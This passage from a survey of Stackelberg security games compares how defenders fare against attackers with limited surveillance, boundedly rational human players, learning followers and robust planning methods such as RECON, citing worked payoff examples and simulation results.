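Most real attackers know something about the defender's probabilities, but not their exact values. A defender who plans for full knowledge plays the SSE strategy, which an attacker with only $k$ samples can only estimate. Two groups of researchers have studied how much the defender loses as a result, and their findings seem to disagree. An and colleagues found large losses in simulated security games. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, proved that the loss in zero-sum games approaches zero as $k$ grows.

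### A Bayesian attacker

In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, An and colleagues let their Bayesian attacker start with any of a family of prior beliefs, the Dirichlet distributions. Each has a weight $\alpha_A$ for every allocation $A$, and if all the weights are 0, the attacker considers all mixed strategies equally likely. After seeing allocation $A$ on $o_A$ of $k$ days, the attacker gives it a probability of

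$$\frac{\alpha_A + o_A + 1}{\sum_A \alpha_A + N + k},$$

where $N$ is the number of possible allocations. The prior works like a stock of imaginary samples, as if the attacker had already seen allocation $A$ on $\alpha_A + 1$ days before starting to watch. The attacker uses these probabilities to estimate the coverage of each target and attacks the one with the highest expected payoff.

Because the defender knows the prior and $k$, it can work out in advance which target the attacker would choose after each possible record of observations. The defender's mixed strategy determines how likely each record is, so the defender looks for the strategy with the best average result over all the records. This optimisation problem is hard, and no available solver is guaranteed to find the best strategy.

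The smallest example in the paper is a zero-sum game with one guard and two targets, worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker. A failed attack is worth 0 to both sides, and the attacker's prior has $\alpha_A = 0$ for both allocations. Let $x$ be the probability that the guard is at target 1. After two samples there are three possible records:

| Where the attacker saw the guard | Probability | Target attacked | Defender's expected loss |
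|---|---|---|---|
| Twice at target 1 | $x^2$ | 2 | $0.99x$ |
| Once at each | $2x(1-x)$ | 1 | $1-x$ |
| Twice at target 2 | $(1-x)^2$ | 1 | $1-x$ |

The average loss is $1 - x - x^2 + 1.99x^3$, which is lowest when $x$ is about 0.61. The SSE strategy puts the guard at target 1 on 50.25% of days, which makes the two targets equally attractive. The defender can guard target 1 much more often than that because an attacker who sees the guard once at each target will think the targets are equally well covered and choose target 1, which is slightly more valuable.

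The gain is small, and it depends on the defender being right about the number of samples.

| Samples the attacker has | Loss with the SSE strategy | Loss with 61% at target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.497 | 0.390 |
| 1 | 0.497 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.497 | 0.470 |
| 3 | 0.497 | 0.532 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.497 | 0.604 |

The SSE strategy loses the same amount whatever the attacker sees, because the two targets are equally good to attack. The 61% strategy loses 0.028 less than the SSE strategy if the attacker has two samples, but 0.106 more if the attacker knows the probabilities. If these are the only two possibilities, a defender choosing between the strategies should prefer the SSE when the chance of full knowledge is above about 21%. The 61% strategy is also worse than the SSE if the attacker has one or three samples.

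More surveillance by the attacker can also help the defender. If the attacker has only one sample, the defender's best strategy in this game is the SSE strategy, and it loses 0.497, more than it loses to an attacker with two samples. Another example in the paper has one guard and three targets, worth 1.3, 1.3 and 1. The defender should guard the third target on about 16% of days if the attacker has two samples, but never if the attacker has three, because no set of three observations would lead the attacker to choose that target. Leaving it unguarded cuts the expected loss from 0.79 under the SSE to 0.65, but an attacker who knew it was unguarded would attack it, and the defender would lose 1.

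### What the simulations found

An and colleagues generated 100 random games with five targets and one guard to measure how much worse the defender does with the SSE strategy in more typical games. They drew rewards between 0 and 100 and penalties between −100 and 0, separately for each side, so the games were general-sum. The table gives the defender's average shortfall compared with the strategy designed for the true number of samples.

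| Actual samples | Defender plans for 1 | Plans for 5 | Plans for 10 | Plans for full knowledge (SSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 41.0 | 21.7 | 0 | 26.2 |

When the attacker has one sample, a defender who uses the SSE loses almost a quarter of the 200-point range of payoffs. Defenders usually lose less by overestimating the number of samples than by underestimating it by the same amount. A defender loses 21.3 by planning for ten samples when the attacker has one, but 41.0 by making the opposite mistake, which is more than they would have lost by using the SSE. A defender who takes this approach but is unsure of $k$ should therefore guess high.

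The size of these losses depends heavily on the attacker's prior. In the default setting, $\alpha_A$ is 10 for each of the five allocations, so the prior carries as much weight as 55 samples, while the attacker has at most ten real ones. An attacker who sees the guard at target 1 on all ten days will estimate its coverage at only 21/65, or 32%, and the coverage of each other target at 17%. The attacker has learned very little from watching. Because the defender knows the prior, it can often predict the attack from the payoffs alone and place the guard at that target.

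Their other results support this explanation. The defender did better when the attacker learned more slowly, and the defender's advantage over the SSE was smaller when the attacker had a prior based on the SSE of a zero-sum version of the game. A real defender would have to guess the attacker's prior.

An and colleagues also used the payoffs from the dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, with eight terminals and one dog team. The strategy designed for limited surveillance again did significantly better than the SSE. The payoffs were real, but the attackers were simulated, with the same kind of prior, so the result is evidence about the airport's game but doesn't show how people would attack the airport. Kouam and Rass also report, in a network-defence model, that a defender can recover some of what it loses by being visible if it carefully shapes the attacker's beliefs through what the attacker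 observes.

### When the attacker decides how long to watch

The defender must know $k$ in this model, which is a strong assumption. In the later model by An and colleagues, each sample carries a penalty and the attacker chooses when to stop watching. That choice depends on the attacker's beliefs, not on the defender's true strategy, so the defender can calculate in advance which records of observations will lead to an attack.

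In tests on random games with payoffs between −10 and 10, the strategy designed for an attacker who chooses when to stop sampling did best, the strategy for a fixed number of samples came second, and the SSE came last. The prior had only the weight of five samples in most of these tests, so a strong prior cannot fully explain the SSE's poor results.

The defender now has to know the penalty for each sample instead of $k$. An and colleagues tested this by letting the defender overestimate a penalty of between 0.2 and 0.6 by up to 0.2. The new strategy lost some of its advantage but still beat the other two. They did not test underestimates, because a lower penalty makes the attacker watch for longer, which requires much more computation. As the penalty falls towards zero, the best strategy approaches the SSE.

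### The bound for zero-sum games

Blum and colleagues took the opposite approach. Instead of designing a better strategy for limited surveillance, they asked how much any such strategy could gain over the SSE. They assume that the attacker simply trusts the tally: if a guard was at a target on 12 days out of 20, the attacker believes its coverage is 60%. They scale all payoffs to lie between −1 and 1. With $m$ guards who can each cover at most $d$ targets, the best strategy against an attacker with $k$ samples beats the SSE strategy by at most

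$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(mdk+1)}{k}} + \frac{2}{mdk+1},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{\ln(mdk)/k}$. The total number of targets does not matter.

The proof starts from the fact that, in a zero-sum game, the SSE strategy is also a minimax strategy. Let $V$ be the defender's payoff from using that strategy against a fully informed attacker. An attacker who misjudges the probabilities may choose a worse target, which helps the defender. The SSE strategy therefore gives the defender at least $V$ against an attacker with $k$ samples, and the proof must then show that no other strategy can give much more than $V$.

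Suppose the defender uses some cleverer strategy. The attacker's tally is a possible mixed strategy, because it is an average of allocations the defender used. The attacker's choice is a best response to the tally, so a defender who played the tally would earn at most $V$. The true coverage of the attacked target may be higher than its coverage in the tally, but if it is higher by at most $\varepsilon$, the defender gains at most $2\varepsilon$ from the difference.

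By Hoeffding's inequality, a larger error is unlikely for any one target, and the attacker needs to consider only the $mdk+1$ targets that are most valuable when unguarded. In $k$ days, the attacker can see the $m$ guards at no more than $mdk$ targets, so the attacker has never seen a guard at at least one target in this group, and will prefer it to any target outside the group. Setting $\varepsilon$ to $\sqrt{\ln(mdk+1)/k}$ and allowing for the small chance of a larger error gives the bound.

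For one guard who can cover one target, the bound comes to:

| Samples | Largest possible gain over the SSE | Share of the payoff range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.88 | 44% |
| 100 | 0.45 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 8% |
| 3,300 | 0.10 | 5% |

The guarantee is weak for the number of samples a terrorist is likely to collect. At one sample a day, the bound takes nine years to fall to 5% of the range. The guarantee is more useful when the attackers are regular fare evaders.

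The true gain may be far below the bound, but the bound cannot be improved much for large $k$, because Blum and colleagues give an example in which the gain is at least of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. In the example's simplest form, one guard protects two targets. The stakes are 1 and −1 at the first target and tiny at the second, and the SSE strategy covers each half the time. The defender can instead cover the first target slightly more than half the time. At least about 16% of the time, the first target is covered no more often than the second in the attacker's tally, and the attacker chooses the first. The defender's gain is roughly $0.16/\sqrt{k+1}$. With 20 samples that is 0.035, while the bound allows 0.88.

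They also show that the gain can stay large if the guards can cover a huge number of targets compared with $k$. They construct $2k$ patrol patterns over a group of targets so that each target is in exactly half of the patterns, but any $k$ patterns leave out at least one target. An attacker with $k$ samples therefore always finds a target in the group that was unguarded in every sample, and attacks it, although it is actually guarded half the time. If catching the attacker is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, the defender gets about 0.5, while the SSE strategy gets almost nothing because it spreads the guards thinly over a much larger set of targets. The construction requires guards who can cover ten targets between them when the attacker has three samples, and about 69 billion when the attacker has 20.

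### Why general-sum games are different

The bound fails in general-sum games, and Blum and colleagues give a counterexample with one guard and two targets that matter:

| Target | Defender: covered / uncovered | Attacker: covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 / −1 | 0 / 1 |

The SSE strategy covers each target half the time. A fully informed attacker is indifferent between the targets, breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks target 1, which gives the defender 0.5. But an attacker with an odd number of samples always sees the guard more often at one target than at the other. Half the time, target 2 looks less well guarded, so the attacker chooses it and the defender gets −0.5. The defender's average is therefore 0, however large the odd number of samples.

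The defender can fix this by guarding target 1 less often, so that even a rough tally will usually show it to be the easier target. Fewer samples call for a larger shift:

| Samples | Best share of days at target 1 | Defender expects | With the SSE strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | about 34% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 101 | about 40% | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1,001 | about 46% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Exact probabilities | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

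In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) studied games where the leader has two actions, the SSE strategy is mixed, and the leader's payoff drops suddenly when the follower switches response. They proved that the payoff from the SSE strategy in these games stays below its ideal value even as the number of samples tends to infinity. A zero-sum game has no such drop, because the leader is indifferent between the follower's responses whenever the follower is.

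Their remedy also works for larger games. Each possible follower response is the best response to a region of leader strategies. The SSE strategy usually lies at a corner of one of these regions, so a small error can put the follower's estimate in a different region and change the response. Muthukumar and Sahai move the strategy slightly into the region's interior. The leader's shortfall then shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$, provided the follower has enough samples for the size of the game. Once the SSE is known, finding the new strategy takes very little extra computation.

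They also proved that the leader can beat the ideal SSE payoff by at most a constant times $\sqrt{1/k}$ in a given game. A defender facing a diligent attacker can therefore gain much more by making its strategy easy to read than by trying to fool the attacker.

This largely reconciles the two sets of results. Blum and colleagues point out that An and colleagues simulated games that were not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, a defender using the SSE still gets at least the payoff it planned for, so the "loss" is only a missed opportunity, but in a general-sum game it may get much less. Muthukumar and Sahai used the same kind of random five-target game, on a smaller scale and with no prior, and found that the SSE did very badly on average. The adjusted strategies did much better, even with many samples.

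The two sets of results would be compatible even if all the games had been zero-sum. With ten samples, the bound allows a gain of 1.16 on a scale of width 2, which corresponds to 116 points in the simulations, where the largest gain was 49.3. The bound also doesn't apply to an attacker with a strong prior, who does not believe the tally. In the game with targets worth 1 and 0.99, an attacker with a strong enough prior will attack target 1 whatever they see. A defender who knows this can guard target 1 every day and lose nothing, instead of losing 0.497 with the SSE strategy.

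Whether the SSE is good enough therefore depends partly on the payoffs that the planner uses. The payoffs for Los Angeles airport are general-sum, but Blum and colleagues point out that PROTECT, the coast guard system, and TRUSTS, which schedules fare inspections, use zero-sum payoffs. They consider the zero-sum assumption "quite mild" in practice. This seems right for fares, where the passenger saves roughly what the operator loses. The assumption is harder to accept when the two sides value targets differently, and using zero-sum payoffs in the model does not make a real attacker's interests the exact opposite of the defender's.

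### How people choose

All these attackers calculate perfectly from whatever they have seen. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested the SSE against people by turning the airport problem into a computer game. Three pirates guard eight doors, and the player tries to steal treasure from behind one of the doors. In total, 218 people played 2,960 games. The players in the main experiments were engineering students, who started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents for each point.

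Players saw the rewards and penalties for both sides at every door. Before choosing, they saw 0, 5 or 20 samples, or the exact coverage probability of each door. One of the four sets of payoffs was zero-sum. The other three were general-sum, and Pita and colleagues chose them so that a small departure from the expected response would significantly harm the defender.

In the first set of payoffs, the SSE strategy should have earned the defender 0.39 points per game, with the attacker choosing door 7. The table shows how many players chose that door.

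| What the players saw | Chose the expected door |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| 5 samples | 7.5% |
| 20 samples | 17.5% |
| Exact probabilities | 12.5% |

Someone picking at random would choose the expected door 12.5% of the time. When players saw the exact probabilities on the screen, the defender averaged −2.19, worse than with a maximin strategy. The players may still have chosen well, since other doors can be as good or almost as good for the attacker. But full knowledge was clearly not enough to produce the response that the SSE relies on.

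Pita and colleagues designed an alternative, COBRA, which makes two allowances for human attackers. The first is for anchoring, the bias that Żychowski and Mańdziuk also gave their simulated attackers. Psychologists have found that people who know nothing about a set of possible events tend to treat them as equally likely, and are slow to move away from this starting point when they get evidence. COBRA assumes that a player who faces the probability $x$ for an allocation perceives it as

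$$x' = \frac{\alpha}{|X|} + (1-\alpha)x,$$

where $|X|$ is the number of possible allocations, here 56. If $\alpha$ is 0, the player sees the true strategy, and if it is 1, the player ignores it and assumes that all allocations are equally likely.

COBRA also allows for imprecise choices. It assumes that a player may pick any door within 2.5 points of the one that looks best, and it optimizes the defender's strategy against whichever of these doors would hurt the defender most.

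When players saw nothing, the defender did best with $\alpha = 1$ in all four sets of payoffs. In the second set, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 improved the defender's average from −1.46 to 0.70. This is evidence for the assumption, built into the simulated attackers, that uninformed attackers start from equal probabilities. But a defender who exploits this puts nearly all the guards at a few attractive doors, so an attacker who did know the probabilities could target the doors left nearly unguarded.

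More surprisingly, anchoring still helped when players knew the exact probabilities. With the first set of payoffs, COBRA with $\alpha$ at 0.37 averaged −0.33, compared with −2.19 for the SSE strategy. Pita and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to reason about a complicated set of probabilities, and that a less evenly spread strategy is easier to evaluate. If so, anchoring helps here for a reason that has little to do with what the attacker has observed.

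The results were less clear in the third set of payoffs. When players knew the probabilities, the SSE strategy was significantly better than the original alternatives, but a new version of COBRA then averaged −1.35 with 40 additional players, compared with −1.5 for the SSE strategy. In the zero-sum game, the SSE strategy did best against players who knew the probabilities, as theory would suggest, while COBRA was significantly better against players with five samples.

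The players were students risking small sums in short computer games. A person planning a serious crime has more time and much more reason to think carefully. Even so, these experiments are better evidence about human choices than simulations in which the attacker applies Bayes' rule.

### Attackers who keep learning

Many offenders act more than once. A fare evader can change their habits as they learn, and the operator can change its inspections in response. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) studies a follower who never sees the leader's current mixed strategy but forecasts it each round and best-responds to the forecast.

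Haghtalab and colleagues require the follower's forecasts to meet a weak form of *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The weaker condition groups rounds by the action that the follower's forecast led to, and requires the average forecast in each group to approach the leader's average strategy in that group. A fare evader's forecasts could be wrong on most days, provided they were right on average both over the days when the evader travelled without a ticket and over the days when the evader bought one.

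In the long run, the leader's average payoff against such a follower cannot exceed the SSE payoff. The argument is similar to the one for zero-sum games. In each group of rounds, the follower best responds to the average forecast, which is nearly the leader's true average strategy. The leader therefore earns about what it would have earned by openly committing to that average, and the SSE is the best such commitment. The result also holds for general-sum games, including security games.

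The leader can also get arbitrarily close to the SSE payoff, even if it doesn't know the follower's payoffs at the start. It first experiments to find out how the follower responds, then settles on a strategy that keeps a safe distance from the point where the follower would switch. Keeping this distance is also Muthukumar and Sahai's remedy. The process may take a very long time, because one term in the guaranteed error shrinks only as $T^{-1/14}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Halving that term would take more than 16,000 times as many rounds.

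The SSE payoff is therefore a good long-run benchmark even though this follower never has full knowledge. How quickly the leader approaches it may depend on how much the leader randomises. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies followers who respond to the frequencies they have seen so far. In several kinds of game, the leader's shortfall after $k$ rounds is at most of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, and this bound is smaller for less random strategies. If the leader always takes the same action, the follower learns the strategy after one round.

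In a driving simulator, Karabag and colleagues found that an autonomous car did better with people when it behaved less randomly than in the full-knowledge solution. But a collision is bad for both the driver and the car, whereas a defender who randomises less becomes easier for an attacker to exploit as well as to understand. The result therefore applies to security games only where the defender wants to steer the attacker towards a particular target.

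Followers who learn in cruder ways can be worse off. A *no-regret* learner ensures that repeating any single action would not have done much better over the whole history. Haghtalab and colleagues cite earlier work in which a leader earns much more than the SSE payoff against some no-regret learners by creating misleading patterns in the history. But the leader has to find such opportunities, and some calculations against learning followers are intractable. *Mean-based* learners favour whichever action has the best average record so far. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) notes that even finding the SSE payoff is intractable against them, and proposes looking for a strategy that no small change would improve. In security games, such a strategy earns the leader as much as the SSE.

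*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a follower who uses UCB1, a standard rule for learning by trial and error. The follower takes each action's average reward, adds a bonus if it has rarely tried that action, and picks the action with the highest total. Its choice depends on the whole history of rewards, whereas the attacker in the standard model responds to the current mixed strategy. A leader can therefore influence the averages and then change its strategy. A metro operator could leave one line almost free of inspectors for a month, then check it heavily while fare evaders still remember it as safe.

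The main result assumes that the leader can see the follower's averages and knows both sides' payoffs. A transport operator would not usually have this information. The manipulation also requires a follower who learns from the results of their own repeated attempts. Someone planning a single attack has only a record of where the guards have been, so there are no earlier results for the defender to manipulate.

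## Whether assuming a stronger attacker is the cautious choice

A defender who doesn't know how much the attacker knows still has to plan for someone. Mutzari and colleagues assume full knowledge partly because they think that overestimating the attacker is the safer mistake. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Any limit the defender assumes on the attacker's knowledge is a guess.
2. If the guess is wrong and the attacker knows more, the consequences can be severe.
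3. If the defender overestimates the attacker, the defence may be less effective than it could have been, but the damage "will not exceed model expectations".
4. The defender should therefore plan for an attacker who knows the mixed strategy.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. In one of An and colleagues' games, the best strategy against an attacker with three samples leaves a target completely unguarded, which is disastrous if the attacker finds out. But the claim about damage, though true in zero-sum games, can be badly wrong in general-sum games like the one Mutzari and colleagues study.

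### When the informed attacker is the most harmful one

Let $U_a(c,t)$ and $U_d(c,t)$ be the two sides' expected payoffs from an attack on target $t$ when the defender uses coverage $c$, and let $t^*$ be the attacker's best target. In a zero-sum game, for every target $t$,

$$U_d(c,t) = -U_a(c,t) \;\ge\; -U_a(c,t^*) = U_d(c,t^*).$$

The right-hand side is what the defender expects against a fully informed attacker. An attacker who picks a different target, through ignorance or carelessness, does no more damage than that. Suppose the thief from the warehouse example could also rob a third warehouse, with goods worth 0.5. The guard still divides the nights between the first two, and each is worth 0.75 to the thief. A thief who overestimates how often the guard is at those two goes to the third, and the owner loses 0.5 instead of 0.75.

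The claim also holds approximately if the game is nearly zero-sum. If the defender's payoff never differs from the negative of the attacker's by more than $\eta$, the same reasoning shows that a misinformed attacker can do at most $2\eta$ more damage than expected.

Mutzari and colleagues, however, chose a general-sum model. This lets the attacker's gain differ from the defender's loss, but it removes the guarantee that a less informed attacker does no more damage than an informed one.

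### An attacker the defender cannot steer

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example of how badly this can go. One guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, but cannot split either pair.

| Target | Defender: covered / uncovered | Attacker: covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| 2 | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| 3 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The attacker never wants to strike target 3 or 4, because they yield at most 1 and target 1 yields at least 2. The defender much prefers an attack on target 1 to one on target 2. If the guard covers the first pair with probability $c$, the attacker expects $5-3c$ from target 1 and $4-c$ from target 2. These are equal at $c = 0.5$, and with any more coverage the attacker prefers target 2. In the SSE, therefore, $c$ is 0.5, and the defender expects $9 + 0.5 = 9.5$ from an attack on target 1. The guard spends the other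 half of the time at targets that nobody will attack, because staying away from the first pair makes target 1 more attractive.

Now suppose the attacker can't see the coverage and expects the guard to be at the first pair every day. This is a sensible belief, since a defender who thinks nobody is watching has no reason to guard targets 3 and 4, and it is what the attacker believes in the Nash equilibrium. The attacker expects 2 from target 1 and 3 from target 2, so it strikes target 2. If the defender is using the SSE strategy, it gets −2.5, 12 points less than it planned for. It would have got −2 by covering the first pair every day.

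| Coverage of the first pair | Attacker sees it | Attacker expects the guard there every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 (SSE) | 9.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.4 | 9.4 | −2.6 |
| 0 | 9 | −3 |

In this game, the defender is better off facing a fully informed attacker. Longer-lasting batteries or a larger payload give an attacker more ways to do harm, but knowledge of the defender's probabilities can reduce the harm, because it lets the defender steer the attacker towards a target where an attack matters less. A defender who assumes full knowledge is then assuming that this steering works.

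The SSE may still be the better choice. If these are the only two kinds of attacker, it has the higher average payoff whenever the chance that the attacker sees the coverage is above 1 in 24, or about 4%. But a defender who wanted the best guarantee would cover the first pair every day.

The claim about damage can also fail when every guard can cover any single target. In Sinha and colleagues' four-target game, a small misjudgement can send the attacker to the target that is worst for the defender. But the SSE strategy in that game is also the Nash strategy, so planning for an attacker who sees nothing would produce the same coverage and the same risk. With the guard who can't split a pair, the two assumptions lead to different strategies, and assuming full knowledge leads to the one with the worse guarantee.

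### How far small adjustments help

The usual reply is that the defender can solve the problem by shifting coverage slightly. In the game with paired targets, setting $c$ to 0.49 makes target 1 worth 0.02 more to the attacker than target 2 and lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.01. But an attacker who thinks $c$ is 0.51 will still choose target 2.

*Pure or Unstable* examines how common this fragility is. It calls an SSE unstable if the follower has another best response to the same commitment that gives the leader less. In a zero-sum game, every SSE is stable. In almost all games with randomly chosen payoffs, the leader has exactly one optimal commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. The potential loss is rarely tiny. Suppose the leader's payoffs are uniformly random between $-W$ and $W$. For large $W$, the probability that the optimal commitment is mixed and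 the leader would lose at most $\Delta$ if the follower broke ties against the leader instead of in its favour is at most of order $\Delta/W$.

This theorem doesn't strictly cover security games, because they are not typical of all games. In the four-target game, the defender's payoff table has 24 entries (six allocations and four targets) but only eight separate numbers, because the payoff depends only on whether the attacked target is covered. Instability is still common in security games. When each guard can cover any single target, the SSE normally leaves every target that the defender sometimes guards equally attractive to the attacker, but attacks on these targets would do the defender equal harm only by coincidence.

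*Pure or Unstable* also warns against staying too close to an unstable commitment, because a follower who gives up a little of its own payoff, perhaps by accident, could greatly harm the leader.

Sometimes even the small adjustment is impossible. Guo, Gan and colleagues, in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, study games with constraints on how the defender can assign its resources. Suppose an air marshal must fly both legs of a return trip, and the two flights are worth the same to the attacker. The attacker is indifferent between them whatever the coverage, so the defender can't make the attacker prefer the one where an attack does less harm. The SSE assumes that the attacker chooses that flight anyway. Guo and colleagues propose the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, which counts only outcomes that the defender can bring about with a tiny change of strategy.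 In their experiments, the SSE was significantly overoptimistic.

### Planning for limited errors

A more cautious defender can set a limit on how large the attacker's errors might be and plan for the most harmful combination within it. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* (Yin, Jain and colleagues, 2011) takes this approach with an algorithm called RECON. It distinguishes between the coverage the defender plans for each target, the coverage the target actually gets, and the coverage the attacker perceives. Actual coverage can differ from the plan by up to $\alpha$, for instance when an urgent cargo inspection takes a dog team away from its terminal. Perceived coverage can differ from actual coverage by up to $\beta$, for instance when the attacker mistakes a passing car for a patrol.

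RECON scores a strategy in three steps:

1. For each target, calculate the highest and lowest payoff that the attacker could expect from it, given the largest possible errors.
2. Find every target whose highest possible payoff is at least as great as the lowest possible payoff of each other target. The attacker might choose any of these.
3. Calculate the defender's payoff from an attack on each of them when the actual coverage is as far below the plan as $\alpha$ allows, and take the lowest figure.

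It then searches for the coverage with the best score. In Yin and colleagues' small example, which is much like Blum and colleagues' two-target game, the defender covers each target half the time and expects a payoff of 5, but gets −5 if the attacker slightly misjudges the coverage. If the attacker's errors can be as large as 0.1, covering one target 40% of the time and the other 60% guarantees the defender almost exactly 4.

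Protection of this kind adds little to the defender's expected loss in the four-target game. The table gives that loss under three plans, assuming the defender carries out each plan perfectly.

| Plan | Coverage of targets 1 to 4 | Attacker knows the coverage | Worst case, errors up to 0.1 | Worst case, any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSE | 50%, 33%, 50%, 67% | 0.50 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Robust to errors of 0.1 | 28%, 39%, 57%, 75% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 3.99 |
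| Maximin | 29%, 26%, 45%, 100% | 0.71 | 1.74 | 2.00 |

The robust plan gives up 0.22 against a fully informed attacker to avoid a possible loss of 4.67 against one whose estimates are wrong by up to 0.1. It moves guards from target 1 to the other three, so that target 1 looks best to the attacker even with the most misleading errors in that range. Once errors can exceed about 0.23, however, the defender can't be sure of drawing the attack to target 1 even by leaving it unguarded. An attacker with 20 daily samples can easily make errors that large.

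Yin and colleagues tested RECON on random games in which the defender had enough guards for a fifth of the targets. With 80 targets, the SSE strategy was expected to earn the defender 2.9 on average, but errors of only 0.01 in execution and observation could reduce this to −7.0. With errors of up to 0.1, RECON guaranteed −0.7, compared with −4.1 for a maximin strategy and −8.0 for the SSE. RECON was bound to score highest because these are worst-case figures, which it is designed to maximise. The SSE strategy's sensitivity to small errors is more striking. A shortcut also made RECON practical to compute, cutting the time with 80 targets from over an hour to 22 seconds.

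### What the protection costs

The price rises with the size of the errors. Jain, Yin and colleagues, in *Addressing Execution and Observation Error in Security Games*, report what RECON can guarantee in a game with five targets and one guard:

| Largest execution error | Largest observation error | Defender's guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 0.02 | −0.49 |
| 0.02 | 0 | −0.60 |
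| 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.70 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.31 |

Mistakes by the defender do more harm than equally large mistakes by the attacker, because they reduce the real protection as well as change what the attacker sees. For comparison, the ordinary SSE strategy in this game can give the defender as little as −3.12 if a slight misjudgement leads the attacker to choose the wrong target.

Guarding against the worst case can give poor results on average. Jain and colleagues also simulated attackers who watch a fixed number of daily allocations and take the observed frequencies as the defender's strategy. In games with ten targets and attackers who had watched 100 allocations, the defender's average payoff was 0.56 with the version of RECON designed for errors of 0.01, but −0.73 with the version designed for errors of 0.1. The latter was worse than the −0.15 from COBRA, Pita and colleagues' method for human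 attackers.

This is surprising at first, because a tally of 100 samples is often off by several percentage points, which makes 0.1 the more realistic limit. But RECON is designed for the case where every error is in the most harmful direction, which rarely happens when errors are random. A defender who uses the largest plausible error in a worst-case method may therefore protect against error far more than they need to. The simulations left out the SSE and maximin strategies because of their poor worst cases, so they don't show whether either would have done better on average.

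### Robust Stackelberg equilibria

RECON needs separate limits for the defender's and the attacker's errors. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, use a single number, $\delta$, for the amount of payoff that the follower might give up. The follower may choose any response that pays less than $\delta$ below the best one, and the leader plans for the most harmful of these:

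$$\max_x \; \min_{j \in BR_\delta(x)} u_l(x,j).$$

Here $x$ is the leader's mixed strategy, $u_l(x,j)$ is the leader's payoff when the follower chooses $j$, and $BR_\delta(x)$ is the set of responses that give the follower a payoff within $\delta$ of its best. The mistake can have any cause, such as the follower misreading the strategy or calculating badly, or the leader being wrong about what the follower wants.

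Gan and colleagues prove that the leader's guaranteed payoff never rises as $\delta$ grows, and that it always lies between the maximin payoff and the SSE payoff. How fast it falls depends on the *inducibility gap*, $\Delta$. For every follower response, the leader has some strategy that makes that response better for the follower than any other by at least $\Delta$. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and $\delta$ is smaller than $\Delta$, the leader's guaranteed payoff is at most $\delta/\Delta$ below the SSE payoff.

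In the proof, the leader gets this guarantee by mostly playing the SSE strategy and, with small probability $\delta/\Delta$, playing one that makes the desired response better for the follower than any other by $\Delta$. The follower then loses at least $\delta$ by choosing anything else.

The game with paired targets follows this pattern. Targets 3 and 4 don't matter for small $\delta$, and the gap for the other two is 1, because never covering the first pair makes target 1 better for the attacker by 1, and always covering it makes target 2 better by 1. For $\delta = 0.2$, the recipe combines 80% of the SSE strategy with 20% of never covering the first pair, which gives $c = 0.4$ and a payoff of 9.4. In general, the defender can guarantee $9.5 - \delta/2$ for $\delta$ up to 1. Just above 1, the guarantee drops from 9 to −2, because the defender can no longer rule out an attack on target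 2. Gan and colleagues show that sudden drops like this can occur once $\delta$ reaches the inducibility gap.

So the reply that robust methods restore safety is correct for an attacker who makes small mistakes, but not for the attacker who never looks and expects the guard at the first pair every day. That attacker chooses target 2 even when $c$ is 0 and they lose a full point by doing so. The defender then gets −3, slightly less than with the SSE.

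Using one number for every kind of mistake also weakens the defender's guarantee. In the four-target game, an error of 0.1 in the perceived coverage changes the apparent value of target 1 by only 0.2 but that of target 4 by 1.5. Such errors could make the attacker give up as much as 2.3. A defender who sets $\delta$ to 2.3 can guarantee a loss of no more than about 0.98, while the RECON plan for the same errors guarantees a loss of no more than 0.72.

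Robust strategies are also hard to compute. Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating one closely is NP-hard in general, although an SSE is easy to compute in the same games. Their exact method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of follower responses, so it is practical only when there are few. An SSE or maximin strategy isn't always a good substitute, since Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both fall short of the robust strategy by at least a quarter of the payoff range.

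### The price of trusting nothing

A defender who doesn't want to guess the size of the attacker's errors can use a maximin strategy. This is reasonable in the four-target game, where the defender guards target 4 every day and never expects to lose more than 2. Against an informed attacker, the best maximin strategy loses only 0.21 more than the SSE.

It can also be a waste. Korzhyk and colleagues give this example, with one guard and two targets:

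| Target | Defender: covered / uncovered | Attacker: covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / −1 | 2 / 3 |
| 2 | −2 / −3 | 0 / 1 |

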